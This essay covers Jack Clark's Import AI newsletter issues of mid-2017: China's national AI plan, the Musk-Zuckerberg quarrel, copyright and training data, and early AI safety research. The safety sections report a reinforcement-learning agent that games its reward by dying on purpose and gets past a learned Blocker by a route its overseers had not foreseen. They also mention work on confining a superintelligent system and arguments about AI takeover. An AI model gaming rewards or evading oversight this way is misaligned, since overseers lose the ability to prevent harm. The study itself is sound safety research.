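# Import AI, July to September 2017: China's AI plan, the argument over AI risk and OpenAI's Dota bot

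## Jack Clark's newsletter in mid-2017

*Import AI* is a weekly newsletter about artificial intelligence research and policy, written by Jack Clark. Each issue collects short items on new papers, products, company deals and government decisions, with Clark's comments. Clark published issues 49 to 61 every Monday from 3 July to 25 September 2017. In those weeks China published its national AI plan, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg quarrelled publicly over the dangers of AI, and a program from the laboratory OpenAI beat professional players at the video game Dota 2.

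Clark was a technology journalist at The Register, a British news site, and at Bloomberg before joining OpenAI in 2016, where he became strategy and communications director. He wrote the newsletter in his spare time, which sometimes showed. Issue no. 50 went out with "TK", a journalist's mark for "to come", in place of two parts of a self-driving system. The nearest dated readership figure is "more than ten thousand experts", from an April 2018 biography on the U.S. House of Representatives website. Witnesses usually supply such biographies themselves, so the word "experts" is probably Clark's or his employer's.

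OpenAI was then less than two years old. In *Import AI*, Clark (2017) called it "a non-profit AGI development lab" and named Musk as its co-chairman. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can do. Nobody had one in 2017, but several organisations had said they aimed to build one. The best known was DeepMind, a London company that Google had bought in 2014.

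### Some terms

Most of the research in these issues is on machine learning, in which a program learns rules from data instead of following rules a programmer wrote. It usually uses a neural network, a chain of simple calculations containing many adjustable numbers. Training changes those numbers a little at a time until the network produces the right outputs. Deep learning uses neural networks with many layers of calculations.

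No. 51, for example, included an item about cassava, a staple crop in much of Africa. Researchers collected 2,756 photographs of plants in Tanzania and cut them into about 15,000 pictures of single leaves. They retrained only the last layer of a network that Google had trained to recognise images, so that it would sort leaves into six classes: healthy, three diseases and two pests. It got about 93% of the test pictures right. Clark thought this was probably too low for use in the field, but he expected tuning and more photographs to raise it.

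Reinforcement learning doesn't use labelled examples. The program learns by trial and error, receiving a numerical reward for good results. In work that Clark described in the same issue, DeepMind put simulated bodies on obstacle courses and rewarded them for moving forward. They eventually learned to run and jump without being shown how. Self-play is reinforcement learning in which the program's opponent is a copy or earlier version of itself, so the opponent improves as the program does. All of this requires compute, the computer processing used to train or run an AI system. The standard hardware for it is the graphics processor, or GPU, a chip first designed for video games.

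Researchers compared their systems on shared tests. The most closely watched was ImageNet, a yearly competition in recognising objects in photographs, which was held for the last time in 2017. AI safety is research on making AI systems do what people intend and avoid serious harm, and it was a small field that year. Some of its arguments depend on the possibility of a hard takeoff, or "foom", in which one AI system improves itself so fast that it outstrips the rest of the world.

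### What an issue contained

A typical item runs to a few paragraphs, with a jokey headline, an account of what the researchers did, a line or two on results, a link and often a list of the software or data they used. Clark's comments are mostly practical. For example, a British and Dutch team reported lipreading software with an accuracy of 96.9% from three camera angles. Clark told readers to take off a few points because the figure was the best of ten runs, then roughly another ten, which he labelled guesswork, because the speakers sat in front of plain backgrounds.

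Sponsors' notices ran between the items. Amplify Partners, a venture capital firm, was a regular sponsor, and a San Francisco AI conference bought space in two issues. A section near the end, "OpenAI Bits & Pieces", was about the papers, code and press coverage of Clark's employer. Nos. 57 and 59 don't have this section, and no. 61 has only its heading.

Every issue closed with "Tech Tales", a short piece of science fiction by Clark, usually set ten or twenty years ahead and often followed by a list of the real technologies behind it. Some of the stories resembled real developments that Clark came across soon afterwards. The story in no. 55 follows a gang that writes fake mattress complaints to order, in language tuned to get past spam filters. Three weeks later Clark reported on University of Chicago researchers whose neural network wrote fake restaurant reviews that got past detection software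 and that readers rated as useful. In no. 56 a bitcoin company turns its chip designers and data centres over to AI. Clark told readers the following week that, a few hours after sending the issue, he had come across a news story about Bitmain, a Chinese bitcoin company doing much the same.

The table gives the main subject of each issue, which is not always the first item in it.

| No. | Date (2017) | Main subject |
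|---|---|---|
| 49 | 3 July | Psychologists' tests applied to neural networks; robot grasping |
| 50 | 10 July | Video games as training grounds for AI |
| 51 | 17 July | Microsoft's new AGI laboratory |
| 52 | 24 July | China's national AI plan |
| 53 | 31 July | Programs that design neural networks |
| 54 | 7 August | Whether work on AI risk makes sense without a hard takeoff |
| 55 | 14 August | Google's tuning software; OpenAI's Dota 2 win |
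| 56 | 21 August | Cheaper automated network design; more on the Dota 2 bot |
| 57 | 28 August | Compute as a strategic resource; Microsoft's AI chips |
| 58 | 4 September | Recognising disguised faces; fake reviews |
| 59 | 11 September | Alliances against Google's TensorFlow software |
| 60 | 18 September | Copyright and training data |
| 61 | 25 September | Robots and jobs in Germany; unreliable research results |

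### Copyright: the item in no. 60

The copyright item is longer than most and shows how Clark handled a difficult source. It also includes a forecast that courts have since tested.

The source was *Artificial Intelligence's Fair Use Crisis*, a law-review article by Benjamin Sobel (2017), then at Harvard's Berkman Center. Fair use is the American doctrine that allows some uses of a copyrighted work without permission. Judges weigh the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, how much the user took and how the use affects the work's market. Sobel argued that the doctrine as it stood threatened either to derail machine learning or to disenfranchise the people whose writing, music and pictures it uses.

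Clark, who worked in the field, began by saying that a few datasets are plainly legal to use, but that developers also train on a huge amount of material without clear permission. He thought this was why most companies said so little about where their data came from, though he gave no source. He offered two examples. Google had trained its automatic email replies on users' emails and then on thousands of romance novels, apparently to make the replies warmer. Jukedeck, a startup, sold customers the copyright in computer-made music, though it was unclear what music its program had learned from. The romance novels are the more awkward case, because Google seems to have wanted them for their writing style.

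The item then describes two possible outcomes. In the first, courts rule that training on other people's work is not fair use. Rights holders can then claim statutory damages, which are set by law and require no proof of actual loss, of at least $750 per infringed work. Because models learn from millions of datapoints, Clark wrote, one adverse ruling could ruin a company. In the second, training is broadly fair use, companies take all the data they can get, nobody pays the authors, and inequality grows. Clark liked neither outcome and relayed two proposed alternatives, which were to tax the parts of a business that profit from machine learning and put the money into funds for authors and artists, or to rethink copyright law completely.

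The dilemma was Sobel's, and Clark mainly added the size of the bill. Sobel had already described the dilemma in an interview, Intellectual Property Watch's *The Dilemma Of Fair Use And Expressive Machine Learning* (2017), and Nieman Lab (2017) printed an extract from it a week before Clark's issue.

He did not work out a total. For 500,000 works, the minimum is 500,000 × $750, or $375 million. A court can award up to $30,000 per work, or up to $150,000 if the infringement was wilful, so the maximum is $75 billion. Clark's reasoning needs correcting, because damages are counted per work, however many datapoints a developer splits it into, and in general only works that their owners registered in time with the US Copyright Office qualify.

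A real case involved close to half a million works. A group of authors sued Anthropic, the AI company that Clark later co-founded, over its use of their books. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup, of the federal court in San Francisco, ruled that training a language model on books was fair use, as was buying printed books and scanning them for that purpose, but that downloading pirated copies to build a permanent library was not. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million such copies. In September 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion for about 482,000 works that qualified for the class, or roughly $3,000 each, which is four times the $750 minimum and a fiftieth of the maximum.

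The settlement was as large as Clark had feared, but it did not ruin Anthropic, which raised $13 billion from investors in the same month. The company paid because of how it had acquired the books, not for the reason Clark gave. If it had bought every book, Alsup's ruling would have left the authors with the price of a copy and no claim over the training. The settlement covers only past conduct, so it is not a licence for future models.

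Other judges set different limits on fair use. Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court ruled for Meta against another group of authors, but only because they had brought too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He thought training without permission would be unlawful in many circumstances. In February 2025 a judge in Delaware had rejected a fair use defence from Ross Intelligence, which had used another company's legal summaries to build a competing search tool. These trial-court rulings do not bind other courts.

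The results fit a later distinction of Sobel's better than they fit the two worlds. In a comment to the US patent office, he separated systems that extract facts nobody authored, such as the geometry of a face in a photograph, from "market-encroaching" ones, which use creative work in a way that endangers the market for that work. He thought market-encroaching uses may not be fair use. Ross lost on roughly that ground, and Chhabria came close to inviting the next group of authors to argue it.

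*Fair Learning*, an article in the *Texas Law Review*, makes a serious case for the other side. It argues that developers have no plausible way to license every text or photograph in a large dataset, so a successful copyright claim would stop the use without getting the owners paid. The Anthropic settlement is weak evidence against this, since Anthropic paid after the fact and for piracy. The licences that News Corp and other large publishers have since sold to OpenAI are better evidence. But a few hundred publishers are much easier to find and pay than millions of individual authors, and for those authors the objection still seems right to methodical sceptics of licensing.

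### Conflicts of interest

In 2017 Clark was reporting on a field in which his employer, OpenAI, competed. One item presented Microsoft's new AGI laboratory, a group of a hundred people, as a competitor to OpenAI and DeepMind. Clark made his connection to OpenAI clear by writing "we" for the company and giving its news its own section, though its work also appeared in the ordinary items.

The thirteen issues give mixed evidence on whether Clark's job as OpenAI's communications director affected his judgement. In no. 50 he credited an OpenAI robotics paper with "unprecedented performance", without the caveats he attached to the lipreading work. Yet he was just as warm about a DeepMind paper on reinforcement learning in no. 53, and in no. 60 he described an OpenAI project on modelling other agents as incredibly early and tested only in toy settings. He does not seem to have treated OpenAI's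 rivals worse. There is clearer evidence that he scrutinised OpenAI's own announcements less, which was perhaps unavoidable given his job.

The newsletter also had less obvious financial connections to companies it covered. In no. 52 Clark reported a $30 million investment in Graphcore, a company designing AI chips. He listed four people from OpenAI among the individual investors, including its co-founders Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, and gave their affiliations without further comment. No. 55 carried a paid advertisement from Facebook, which Clark marked as sponsored, seeking someone to write about the company's AI research. The same issue included two news items about that research.

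Clark has a larger stake in the events he reports now than he did in 2017, when he was a salaried employee of OpenAI, then a non-profit. He left OpenAI and in 2021 co-founded Anthropic with several former colleagues, and went on to lead its policy work. Anthropic competes with OpenAI and Google and lobbies governments on the rules for AI, so a founder's shares gain or lose value with the events Clark covers. The newsletter, which he now publishes first on Substack, was still appearing in 2026 and covering those companies and rules.

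## July 2017: China's national AI plan

*Import AI* no. 52, of 24 July 2017, opens with a plan that the Chinese government had released four days earlier. Under the plan, governments and companies would invest far more in AI to make China a world leader by 2030. Clark thought the plan was partly a response to AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for playing the ancient Chinese board game Go, which had just beaten the world's top player. "AlphaGo was China's Sputnik moment," he wrote, referring to the 1957 Soviet satellite that shocked the United States into a national effort. He added that the United States, meanwhile, "consistently cuts its own science funding" and risked losing its technical lead in some areas.

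The item is three sentences long, and Clark based it on press reports. The first full English version of the plan, DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), came out eight days later.

### What the State Council planned

The State Council, China's cabinet, finished the New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan on 8 July. The plan ranked China second in the world for AI papers and patents, and in the lead in speech and image recognition. But it acknowledged that China had no major original results in basic theory, core algorithms or high-end chips, and far too few leading researchers. It set three deadlines.

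| Deadline | China's standing | Core AI industry (yuan) | Related industries (yuan) | Law and ethics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Level with the most advanced countries | Over 150 billion | Over 1 trillion | First ethical norms and regulations in some areas |
| 2025 | World-leading in some technologies | Over 400 billion | Over 5 trillion | First AI laws; ability to assess and control safety |
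| 2030 | The world's main centre of AI innovation | Over 1 trillion | Over 10 trillion | More complete laws and ethical norms |

A trillion yuan was then worth about $150 billion. In his Oxford University study *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, Jeffrey Ding (2018) pointed out that the targets are for gross output, which counts sales to other industries as well as sales to final buyers. He compared them with a market research firm's estimate that the industry produced 10 billion yuan in 2016 and would reach about 15 billion in 2017. Output would then have to more than double every year to reach the target of 150 billion in 2020. After that, growth of about 22% a year would meet the 2025 target and 20% a year the 2030 one. The growth needed by 2020 would be lower if officials were already counting more companies as AI companies than the market researchers did, a possibility Ding allowed for.

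The plan included no budget. Its main instrument, labelled "1 + N", combined one new state megaproject for basic theory and shared technology with the existing national programmes in fields such as chips, robotics and brain science. Local governments would run trial zones and industrial parks. Companies would choose which technologies to pursue and take the lead on product standards, and the state would offer them tax breaks, public data and help with buying foreign firms. Universities would open AI institutes and recruit abroad.

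Under a separate part of the plan on the armed forces, universities, companies and arms makers would share research platforms and technical standards, and the military would use AI in command decisions, war-gaming and equipment. The plan also calls for systems that detect changes in "group cognition" and public psychology early, and describes such systems as irreplaceable for keeping society stable. Clark did not mention the military proposals or the monitoring systems.

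He also left out the passages on safety, ethics and law, which take up a good part of the plan's section on supporting measures, so readers of no. 52 would not have known that China had any interest in the subject. The State Council called for research into civil and criminal liability, a way of tracing who is responsible when an AI system does harm, a code of conduct for developers, and plans for emergencies. Regulators would supervise a system from the design of its algorithm to its use, and would test for risk, uncertainty and interpretability, meaning how far people can understand a system's decisions. The State Council expected jobs to be the main problem in the near term and social ethics in the long term, and listed "robot alienation" among the problems for international study. None of this was binding in 2017, and because the government also wanted to monitor public psychology, it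 isn't clear whether the "controllable" AI it promised meant control over AI or over people.

In *Beijing's AI Strategy*, an August 2017 article for the Council on Foreign Relations, Lorand Laskai found few concrete steps in the plan. He thought it mainly signaled to officials what the leadership wanted, and that it was also an attempt by the Ministry of Science and Technology to win back control of AI policy from other ministries and the national academies.

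### Did AlphaGo cause it?

AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol of South Korea by four games to one in Seoul between 9 and 15 March 2016. It beat Ke Jie of China, the world number one, by three games to none in Wuzhen between 23 and 27 May 2017. The Chinese authorities blocked live coverage of the match against Ke.

Clark got the Sputnik comparison from the *New York Times*, whose reporter had spoken to two professors who advised the government on AI. According to Quartz's summary of the article, the professors said the Go defeats had played a role in the plan. Ding, citing the same article, attributed the Sputnik phrase to the professors and wrote that the shock came from the Lee match, after which officials immediately began to rethink AI policy. The claim therefore came from only two people, though both were close to the drafting.

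Ding nevertheless listed it as a myth that China's AI planning began with the 2017 plan. State support for frontier technologies like AI dated back to a 2006 science plan, which launched sixteen megaprojects. "Internet Plus", a 2015 programme to spread digital technology through the economy, was closely tied to AI. In 2016 the government issued a three-year AI plan and a robotics plan, and ranked AI sixth among 69 tasks for emerging industries. It made AI a megaproject in February 2017, and in June the city of Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund.

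The list shows that the plan had precedents, but it is weaker evidence against the claim that AlphaGo mattered. Most of the AI-specific items on it came after the Lee match in March 2016, so the match could have influenced them too, though this is unlikely for the robotics plan, which appeared only a month later. Ding reported that Chinese internet searches for "artificial intelligence" had their biggest spike of 2016 just after AlphaGo's win, and that military thinkers held a workshop on the match that April. He also suggested that American policy was an influence. Some analysts had noticed similarities between the 2017 plan and three AI reports from the Obama administration, the first of which came out in October 2016.

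The Ke Jie match is a much weaker candidate. It ended six weeks before the State Council finished the plan, and the megaproject was already three months old by then. Yet later accounts cite this match instead. Kai-Fu Lee, a venture capitalist who once ran Google in China, called AlphaGo's victories China's Sputnik moment in a passage, published by the Asia Society, about watching the Ke Jie match from Beijing. The South China Morning Post's *China has a competitive AI game plan but success will need cooperation* explicitly dates the shock to 2017. Clark's "helped provoke" was more careful, and it is probably right if it refers to the Lee Sedol match.

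### American science funding

Clark's remark about American cuts was wrong as a description of 2017. According to Axios' *China declares AI war with U.S*, published the same week as the plan, the Trump administration was trying to reduce government spending on science. Its 2018 budget request would have cut the National Institutes of Health (NIH) by about a fifth and the National Science Foundation (NSF) by 11%, but Congress refused. In May 2017, two months before Clark's item, Congress had already given the NIH $2 billion more and kept the NSF level at about $7.5 billion. In March 2018 it added another $3 billion for the NIH and about 4% for the NSF.

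Clark may have had a longer period in mind. Federal research spending fell in real terms between 2010 and 2013, and it had been shrinking as a share of the economy for decades. But public money was a small part of American AI funding. Axios put unclassified federal spending on AI research at about $1 billion a year in 2015 and 2016, and noted that the big technology companies were spending billions more. Clark compared a Chinese plan for both public and private investment with the American public budget alone.

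### Contest wins and a chip company

Over the next few weeks Clark collected evidence that China was already catching up. In No. 52 he reported that Chinese teams had won two of the three main categories at the last ImageNet competition. The winning error rate in classification was 2.25%, down from about 15% in 2012. An error means the right label was not among a program's five best guesses. The following week he reported that Malong, a Chinese startup, had won WebVision, a contest to classify 2.4 million images taken from Flickr and Google's image search. The labels on such images are often wrong. Malong first trained its program on the images it judged clean, then added the noisy ones, and finished with an error rate of about 5.2%.

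No. 55 covered ActivityNet, a contest in recognising what people are doing in short videos. Tsinghua University and the search company Baidu came first, and their program's top guess was right 81.4% of the time. A team from Hong Kong, Zurich and Shenzhen was second and DeepMind fourth. Clark commented that progress had been slow. He gave the previous year's winning top-guess accuracy as 93.23%, but that figure is average precision, a different measure, on a different set of videos, so the two can't be compared.

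Clark took the wins as a sign of China's investment in AI, but cautioned that many organisations test themselves on ImageNet privately and enter the competition only when publicity would help them. The winners' nationality is also not clear-cut. The classification team came from Momenta, a Beijing startup, and the University of Oxford. It trained one of its networks on 64 graphics processors from Nvidia, an American company, and built on a type of network that Microsoft had developed at its Beijing laboratory.

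Ding scored each country's share of world AI capability in chips, data, research and commercial activity. The United States got 33 out of 100 and China got 17, leading only in data. Data would have to count more than four times as much as each of the other measures for the two countries to tie. Ding called the index a first cut, and its choice of measures is open to argument, but unlike an image recognition contest, it covers chips.

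The State Council had admitted that chips were a weakness, and in no. 56 Clark reported investment in them. Cambricon, a Chinese designer of AI processors, had raised $100 million from a fund linked to a state investment corporation and from companies including Alibaba and Lenovo. Clark noted that TSMC could make Cambricon's chips cheaply with an old manufacturing process. TSMC is Taiwanese, so the chips would depend on a factory outside Beijing's control.

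### Eighty exabytes of heart scans

The "number of the week" in no. 56 was 80 exabytes, or 80 billion gigabytes. Clark, relying on a Bloomberg story, gave this as the size of a collection of heart ultrasound videos that the authorities had shared with companies in Fuzhou, a city of 7 million people. That is about 11,000 gigabytes per resident. A heart ultrasound examination takes up roughly a gigabyte, so the figure would mean thousands of examinations for every resident.

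The figure can't be right, and an error in Clark's arithmetic made this harder to notice. For comparison, he gave the size of the 2014 ImageNet data as 200 gigabytes, which he converted to 0.002 exabytes instead of 0.0000002. This made the Fuzhou collection seem 40,000 times the size of ImageNet, when the reported figure would make it 400 million times the size. Perhaps somebody mistook the unit. Eighty petabytes would be 11 gigabytes per resident, and 80 terabytes would be 11 megabytes, and either is at least possible.

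The number rested on a belief, common at the time, that China's mass of data gave it an advantage. Ding's index partly supports that belief. Ding added that China's restrictions on moving data across its borders both protected and hampered its companies, and that a new data protection law might end their easy access to personal information. The government is still working on health data. Caixin Global's *China Unveils Ambitious Plan to Weave AI Into Healthcare System* (2025) reported a target of high-quality health datasets by 2027, a decade after the Fuzhou project.

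### Project Maven and Putin's remark

In no. 55 Clark covered Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to have software pick out objects in surveillance footage, and quoted an official as saying "We are in an AI arms race". The official was Drew Cukor, a Marine colonel. In the Department of Defense's *Project Maven to Deploy Computer Algorithms to War Zone by Year’s End*, he went straight on to talk about industry and the five big internet companies, so his point was that the military was behind Google. Readers would naturally have thought he meant a race with China, whose plan Clark had covered three weeks earlier. The memo that set up the project did refer to "increasingly capable adversaries and competitors", so rivalry between states was part of the reasoning, but the first job was to recognise 38 classes of objects, mainly for the war against Islamic State.

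The material was video and still images, but Clark also described it as signals intelligence, which normally means intercepted communications. Cukor hoped that one analyst would eventually do the work of two or three. The team met its deadline and had the software running in Somalia by the end of 2017, but according to Lawfare, the special forces there found it useless and disconnected it.

No. 58 gave Vladimir Putin a mock award for the "Everything Is Fine" quote of the week, after he said that whoever leads in AI "will become the ruler of the world". Putin was speaking to Russian students on the first day of the school year. The newsletter didn't mention that he also said nobody should have a monopoly on the technology and that Russia would share what it learned. Russia had no AI programme on the scale of China's or America's, so the remark is better evidence of how leaders had begun to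 talk about AI than of what they were doing.

### The plan since 2017

According to official figures, China easily beat its industrial targets. In mid-2023 the industry ministry put the core AI industry at 500 billion yuan, already above the 2025 target of 400 billion. In January 2026 it said it expected the 2025 total to exceed 1.2 trillion, which would also pass the 2030 target. That would be 120 times the market researchers' estimate for 2016. Some of this is real growth, but the totals depend heavily on what counts as core. Ding had warned that the line between core and related industries was fuzzy, and officials have an incentive to define the core broadly when they report on a target.

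The legal targets are easier to check. China issued binding rules on recommendation algorithms in 2022 and on generative AI, which produces text and images, in 2023. It still had no general AI law at the end of 2025, but amendments adding AI to its cybersecurity law took effect in January 2026. These measures roughly meet the modest goal of "initial" laws and regulations.

Whether China has met its goal of world-leading technology depends on the technology. As the 2020 deadline approached, Scientific American's *Will China Overtake the U.S. in Artificial Intelligence Research?* described impressive gains in the quality of Chinese research. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that came close to the best American ones on reasoning problems. The American investor Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", this time with a Chinese advance shocking Americans.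 As of early December 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese. The strongest models overall are American, and the Chinese ones are some months behind. China has therefore reached its 2025 goal of leading in some areas, but it is not yet the main centre of innovation it hopes to be by 2030.

Chips remain China's weak point in AI. Xi Jinping told the Politburo in October 2018 that China must have core AI technologies in its own hands, according to CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank. The United States made this urgent by restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China from October 2022. MERICS, a German institute that studies China, judges in its overview *Artificial Intelligence* that Chinese companies still can't match American-designed chips, but that Chinese models may be good enough for the industrial and military tasks the state wants them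 for.

Those jobs are now central to policy. In August 2025 the State Council issued an "AI+" action plan to spread AI through the economy, with milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. The council wants uptake of AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to exceed 90% by 2030. Scott Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, argued that this won't work. In Johnson's (2025) reading for the Jamestown Foundation, the leadership wants both breakthroughs at the frontier and everyday use that earns money and political support, and treats these aims as reinforcing each other. The party's proposals for the 2026–2030 five-year plan call for carrying out AI+ in full.

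Clark's answer to Chinese competition has changed. In 2017 he worried about American research budgets. In June 2025, by then at Anthropic, he told a House committee that the United States should strengthen its controls on chip exports to China. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it stands to gain from such controls, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. A more serious problem for the argument is Clark's own claim, in the headline of a January 2025 issue of Import AI, that DeepSeek's release meant "AI proliferation is guaranteed". If so, export controls can delay China's access to powerful AI and limit how much of it China can run, but they cannot prevent China from getting it.

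## July 2017: Musk, Zuckerberg and the newsletter's coverage of AI risk

On 15 July 2017, two days before *Import AI* no. 51, Elon Musk told a meeting of US governors in Rhode Island that AI was a "fundamental risk to the existence of human civilization". The Associated Press reported that he had first asked some of them to lift the state laws that stop Tesla from selling cars directly to buyers.

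Brian Sandoval, the governor of Nevada, had asked Musk whether robots would take everybody's jobs. In e-Discovery Team's transcript, *Elon Musk Governor’s Interview*, Musk begins his answer by saying he had seen the most advanced AI and people should be really concerned about it. He thought people would not know how to react until they saw robots killing people in the street. He wanted governments to regulate AI before that happened, because he thought it would be too late by the time they reacted.

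Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, replied eight days later, on Sunday 23 July, when a viewer asked about Musk's fears during a live broadcast. As Lui (2017) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Says Elon Musk Is Drumming Up ‘Doomsday Scenarios’*, Zuckerberg said that he was really optimistic about AI, didn't understand people who "drum up these doomsday scenarios", and thought it was "pretty irresponsible".

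Early on Tuesday 25 July somebody asked Musk about this on Twitter. According to AFP's *Musk, Zuckerberg duel over artificial intelligence* (2017), he answered that he had discussed the subject with Zuckerberg and that Zuckerberg's understanding of it was "limited". That evening Zuckerberg published a post about AI in health care and self-driving cars, and mentioned that a Facebook paper had just won an award at a leading computer vision conference. In *Mark Zuckerberg Argues Against Elon Musk’s View of Artificial Intelligence… Again* (2017), Vanian interpreted the mention of the award as a reply to the tweet.

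Musk gave a milder account on 2 August, during a call with Tesla's investors. He said he did not want to stop AI development and that AI would bring great benefits. He said government should have "at least insight" into anything that put the public at risk, and could then decide which rules were appropriate.

### What they disagreed about

The quarrel mixed three questions: how dangerous AI is, whether warning people about the danger does harm, and whether governments should act before any harm occurs.

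Neither man argued much about the size of the danger. Musk appealed to what he had seen, which his audience couldn't check. He also gave an example of how AI might do harm without malice, which he repeated in a Werner Herzog documentary. An AI told to maximise the value of a share portfolio might buy defence stocks and start a war. Zuckerberg answered with the benefits he expected within five to ten years, but a technology can be both useful and dangerous, and Musk never denied that AI was useful.

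Keiran Harris made a fuller case for Musk's side in Quillette's *Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, and the Importance of Taking AI Risks Seriously*. Harris worried that a much more intelligent system might harm people out of indifference, as people swat a mosquito at dinner without hating mosquitoes. If the system could also modify itself, a small error in its goals might be disastrous. Harris rejected the reply that all this is a century off, arguing that nobody is relieved to hear that a climate catastrophe is fifty years away. Pedro Domingos, a machine-learning professor at the University of Washington, disagreed with Musk and said that many experts had tried to teach him the difference between real and imaginary dangers.

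Zuckerberg called the warnings irresponsible because, he said, arguing against AI meant arguing against safer cars and better diagnosis of disease. If warnings delay such advances, people die who might have lived. But he offered no evidence of a delay, and spending on AI kept rising for years afterwards. The warnings may even have sped up the field, because fear of badly built AI was one of the reasons Musk and others gave for founding OpenAI.

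They were further apart on regulation. Zuckerberg wanted developers to take care over how they built AI, and said he found calls to slow down hard to understand. Musk wanted a public regulator. Korosec (2017), in *Elon Musk Thinks Governments Should Study Artificial Intelligence*, read Musk's August remarks as an attempt to "dial things back a bit". His tone was certainly calmer, but he had already told the governors that a new agency should first gain insight into what AI developers were doing, and that rules should come afterwards. Most of the coverage had left this out.

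Andrew Ng, formerly chief scientist at Baidu, thought the dispute was a distraction. China Daily reported that he congratulated Zuckerberg on Twitter for speaking out against "AI fear mongering". According to VentureBeat, he told an audience in San Francisco a few hours after Musk's tweet that he saw no clear path for AI to surpass human intelligence and wished people would concentrate on lost jobs. Musk's exchange with Sandoval rather supports him, since the governor asked about jobs and Musk talked first about killer robots, though he did go on to predict that robots would do everything better than people. Ng's forecast has held up less well, because AI systems now outperform most people, and some experts, at many kinds of intellectual work. The risk he called science fiction and the job losses he worried about therefore have the same cause.

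### Musk's one sentence in the newsletter

Clark covered the governors' meeting in one sentence at the end of no. 51, under the heading "Government should monitor progress in AI". Clark wrote that Musk, OpenAI's co-chairman, had said governments might want to start tracking AI capabilities so they would be better prepared if the time came to regulate. This fairly summarises the part of the speech that most reporters missed, but it leaves out everything that made the speech news, including the claim that civilisation was at risk. No issue from no. 49 to no. 61 has an item on Musk's quarrel with Zuckerberg.

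Yet every issue of the newsletter from no. 50 to no. 58 had at least one item on AI safety or misuse. No. 53, for example, described a paper on how to confine a superintelligent system during its training, perhaps by keeping it in a virtual world with few clues that anything existed outside it.

### Blocking an agent's mistakes

Musk had argued that with AI, governments can't wait for the first accident. No. 52 covered a much smaller version of that problem. A program trained by reinforcement learning learns that an action is bad by trying it, which is too dangerous if a single try could kill somebody. In *Trial without Error*, Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) tested a method meant to let a program learn a task without a single catastrophe, using three Atari games.

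The method has three steps.

1. A person watches a new program play a slowed-down game for about 4.5 hours. Whenever the program proposes a catastrophic action, the person blocks it and substitutes a safe one, and the program receives a penalty.
2. The researchers use the record of these decisions to train a neural network, the "Blocker", to imitate the person. They set it to block anything even moderately suspicious, because a false alarm costs little and a miss is a catastrophe.
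3. The Blocker takes over and the game runs at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours. It never stops watching.

Losing an Atari game harms nobody, so the researchers had to choose what to count as a catastrophe. In Pong, a table-tennis game, the catastrophe was moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen. In Space Invaders it was shooting one's own defensive barriers, and in Road Runner it was losing a life on the first level. They chose only catastrophes that a player can avoid at the last moment, so the human overseer needed no skill at the game.

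Without oversight, the programs caused more than ten thousand catastrophes in each game. With it, they caused none in Pong or Space Invaders and still learned to play well. The Pong Blocker even stopped a program that the researchers had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone.

They also tried penalties without blocking, and the catastrophes never stopped. Even after mastering Pong, a program attempted one about once in 80 games. The rate fell to a quarter of that when the researchers switched off further learning, and to zero when they also removed the randomness from its choices. Their explanation is that a network which no longer experiences a disaster gradually forgets what it learned about it, and has to cause another to relearn it.

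The results were worse in Road Runner. Dying at the right moment on the first level sends the player back to repeat part of it, and the program could score more that way than on the harder second level. An early Blocker stopped the usual form of this trick, but after 16 million frames the program learned to run along the very top of the screen to the corner and wait there for the Coyote to kill it. The Blocker's training data apparently included nothing similar. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mislabelled training examples and retrained the Blocker, which cut deaths to 0.0001 per frame, a fiftieth of the rate without oversight.

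The cost in human time is a bigger obstacle. Saunders and colleagues estimated it as

time = seconds per observation × observations per catastrophe × catastrophes needed for training

For Pong this was 0.8 × 166 × 120, or about four and a half hours. The middle number, the observations per attempted catastrophe, was low only because a beginner blunders often. If a program already avoided the forbidden zone, it would attempt a catastrophe perhaps once in 100,000 observations, and supervising it would take 110 days. So the safer a program is at the start, the longer a person must watch it to collect enough mistakes. For Montezuma's Revenge, a harder Atari game, the researchers expected to need at least a year.

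Clark described the basic method correctly but missed most of this. He said he would like to see it scaled up and that it could be interesting to measure how much human time such systems need, but the researchers had already measured this and concluded that their version would not scale. He left out the Road Runner failure. He also explained the Pong rule as good tactics, although the forbidden zone was arbitrary, and described catastrophes as moves that guarantee "sub-optimal performance". The researchers had instead distinguished catastrophes, such as hitting a pedestrian, from poor performance that a learner is allowed, such as driving slowly.

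### Hanson's case for waiting

Two weeks later, in no. 54, Clark summarised Robin Hanson's argument that most such research was premature. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, had debated AI risk for years with Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organisation in Berkeley. Clark's headline was that without a hard takeoff there is "likely no point" in working on AI risk. Hanson's reasoning goes roughly as follows.

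- Companies, cities and states are already more powerful than any individual, and in most respects cleverer. Their owners and managers have good reasons to keep control of them, and when they fail, law, competition, social norms and politics usually contain the damage.
- The same institutions should be able to contain AI systems, unless one system outgrows all the others together.
- That would require a team that is tiny on a global scale to become better than the rest of the world combined, within hours or months, at improving its AI or at taking other people's resources. Hanson thought this unlikely.
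- Nobody yet knows what advanced AI will look like. Money saved now will buy more later, when researchers have real systems to study.

Hanson concluded that society should mostly wait, a view Clark slightly overstated. Hanson accepted that developers should worry about controlling their own systems. He also allowed that the public had one other reason for concern, if people wanted the present generation to control all future ones, though he didn't want that himself.

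The second premise is the most doubtful. Laws and property rights work among parties of roughly similar ability, but they have often failed people who faced a much stronger power. AI systems might gain control of the economy over several years, with no single system in the lead, and leave people with little. Hanson answered that the systems would keep one another in check, and that people could use the friendlier ones to help control the rest. That requires someone to know how to build a friendly system, which safety researchers were trying to work out.

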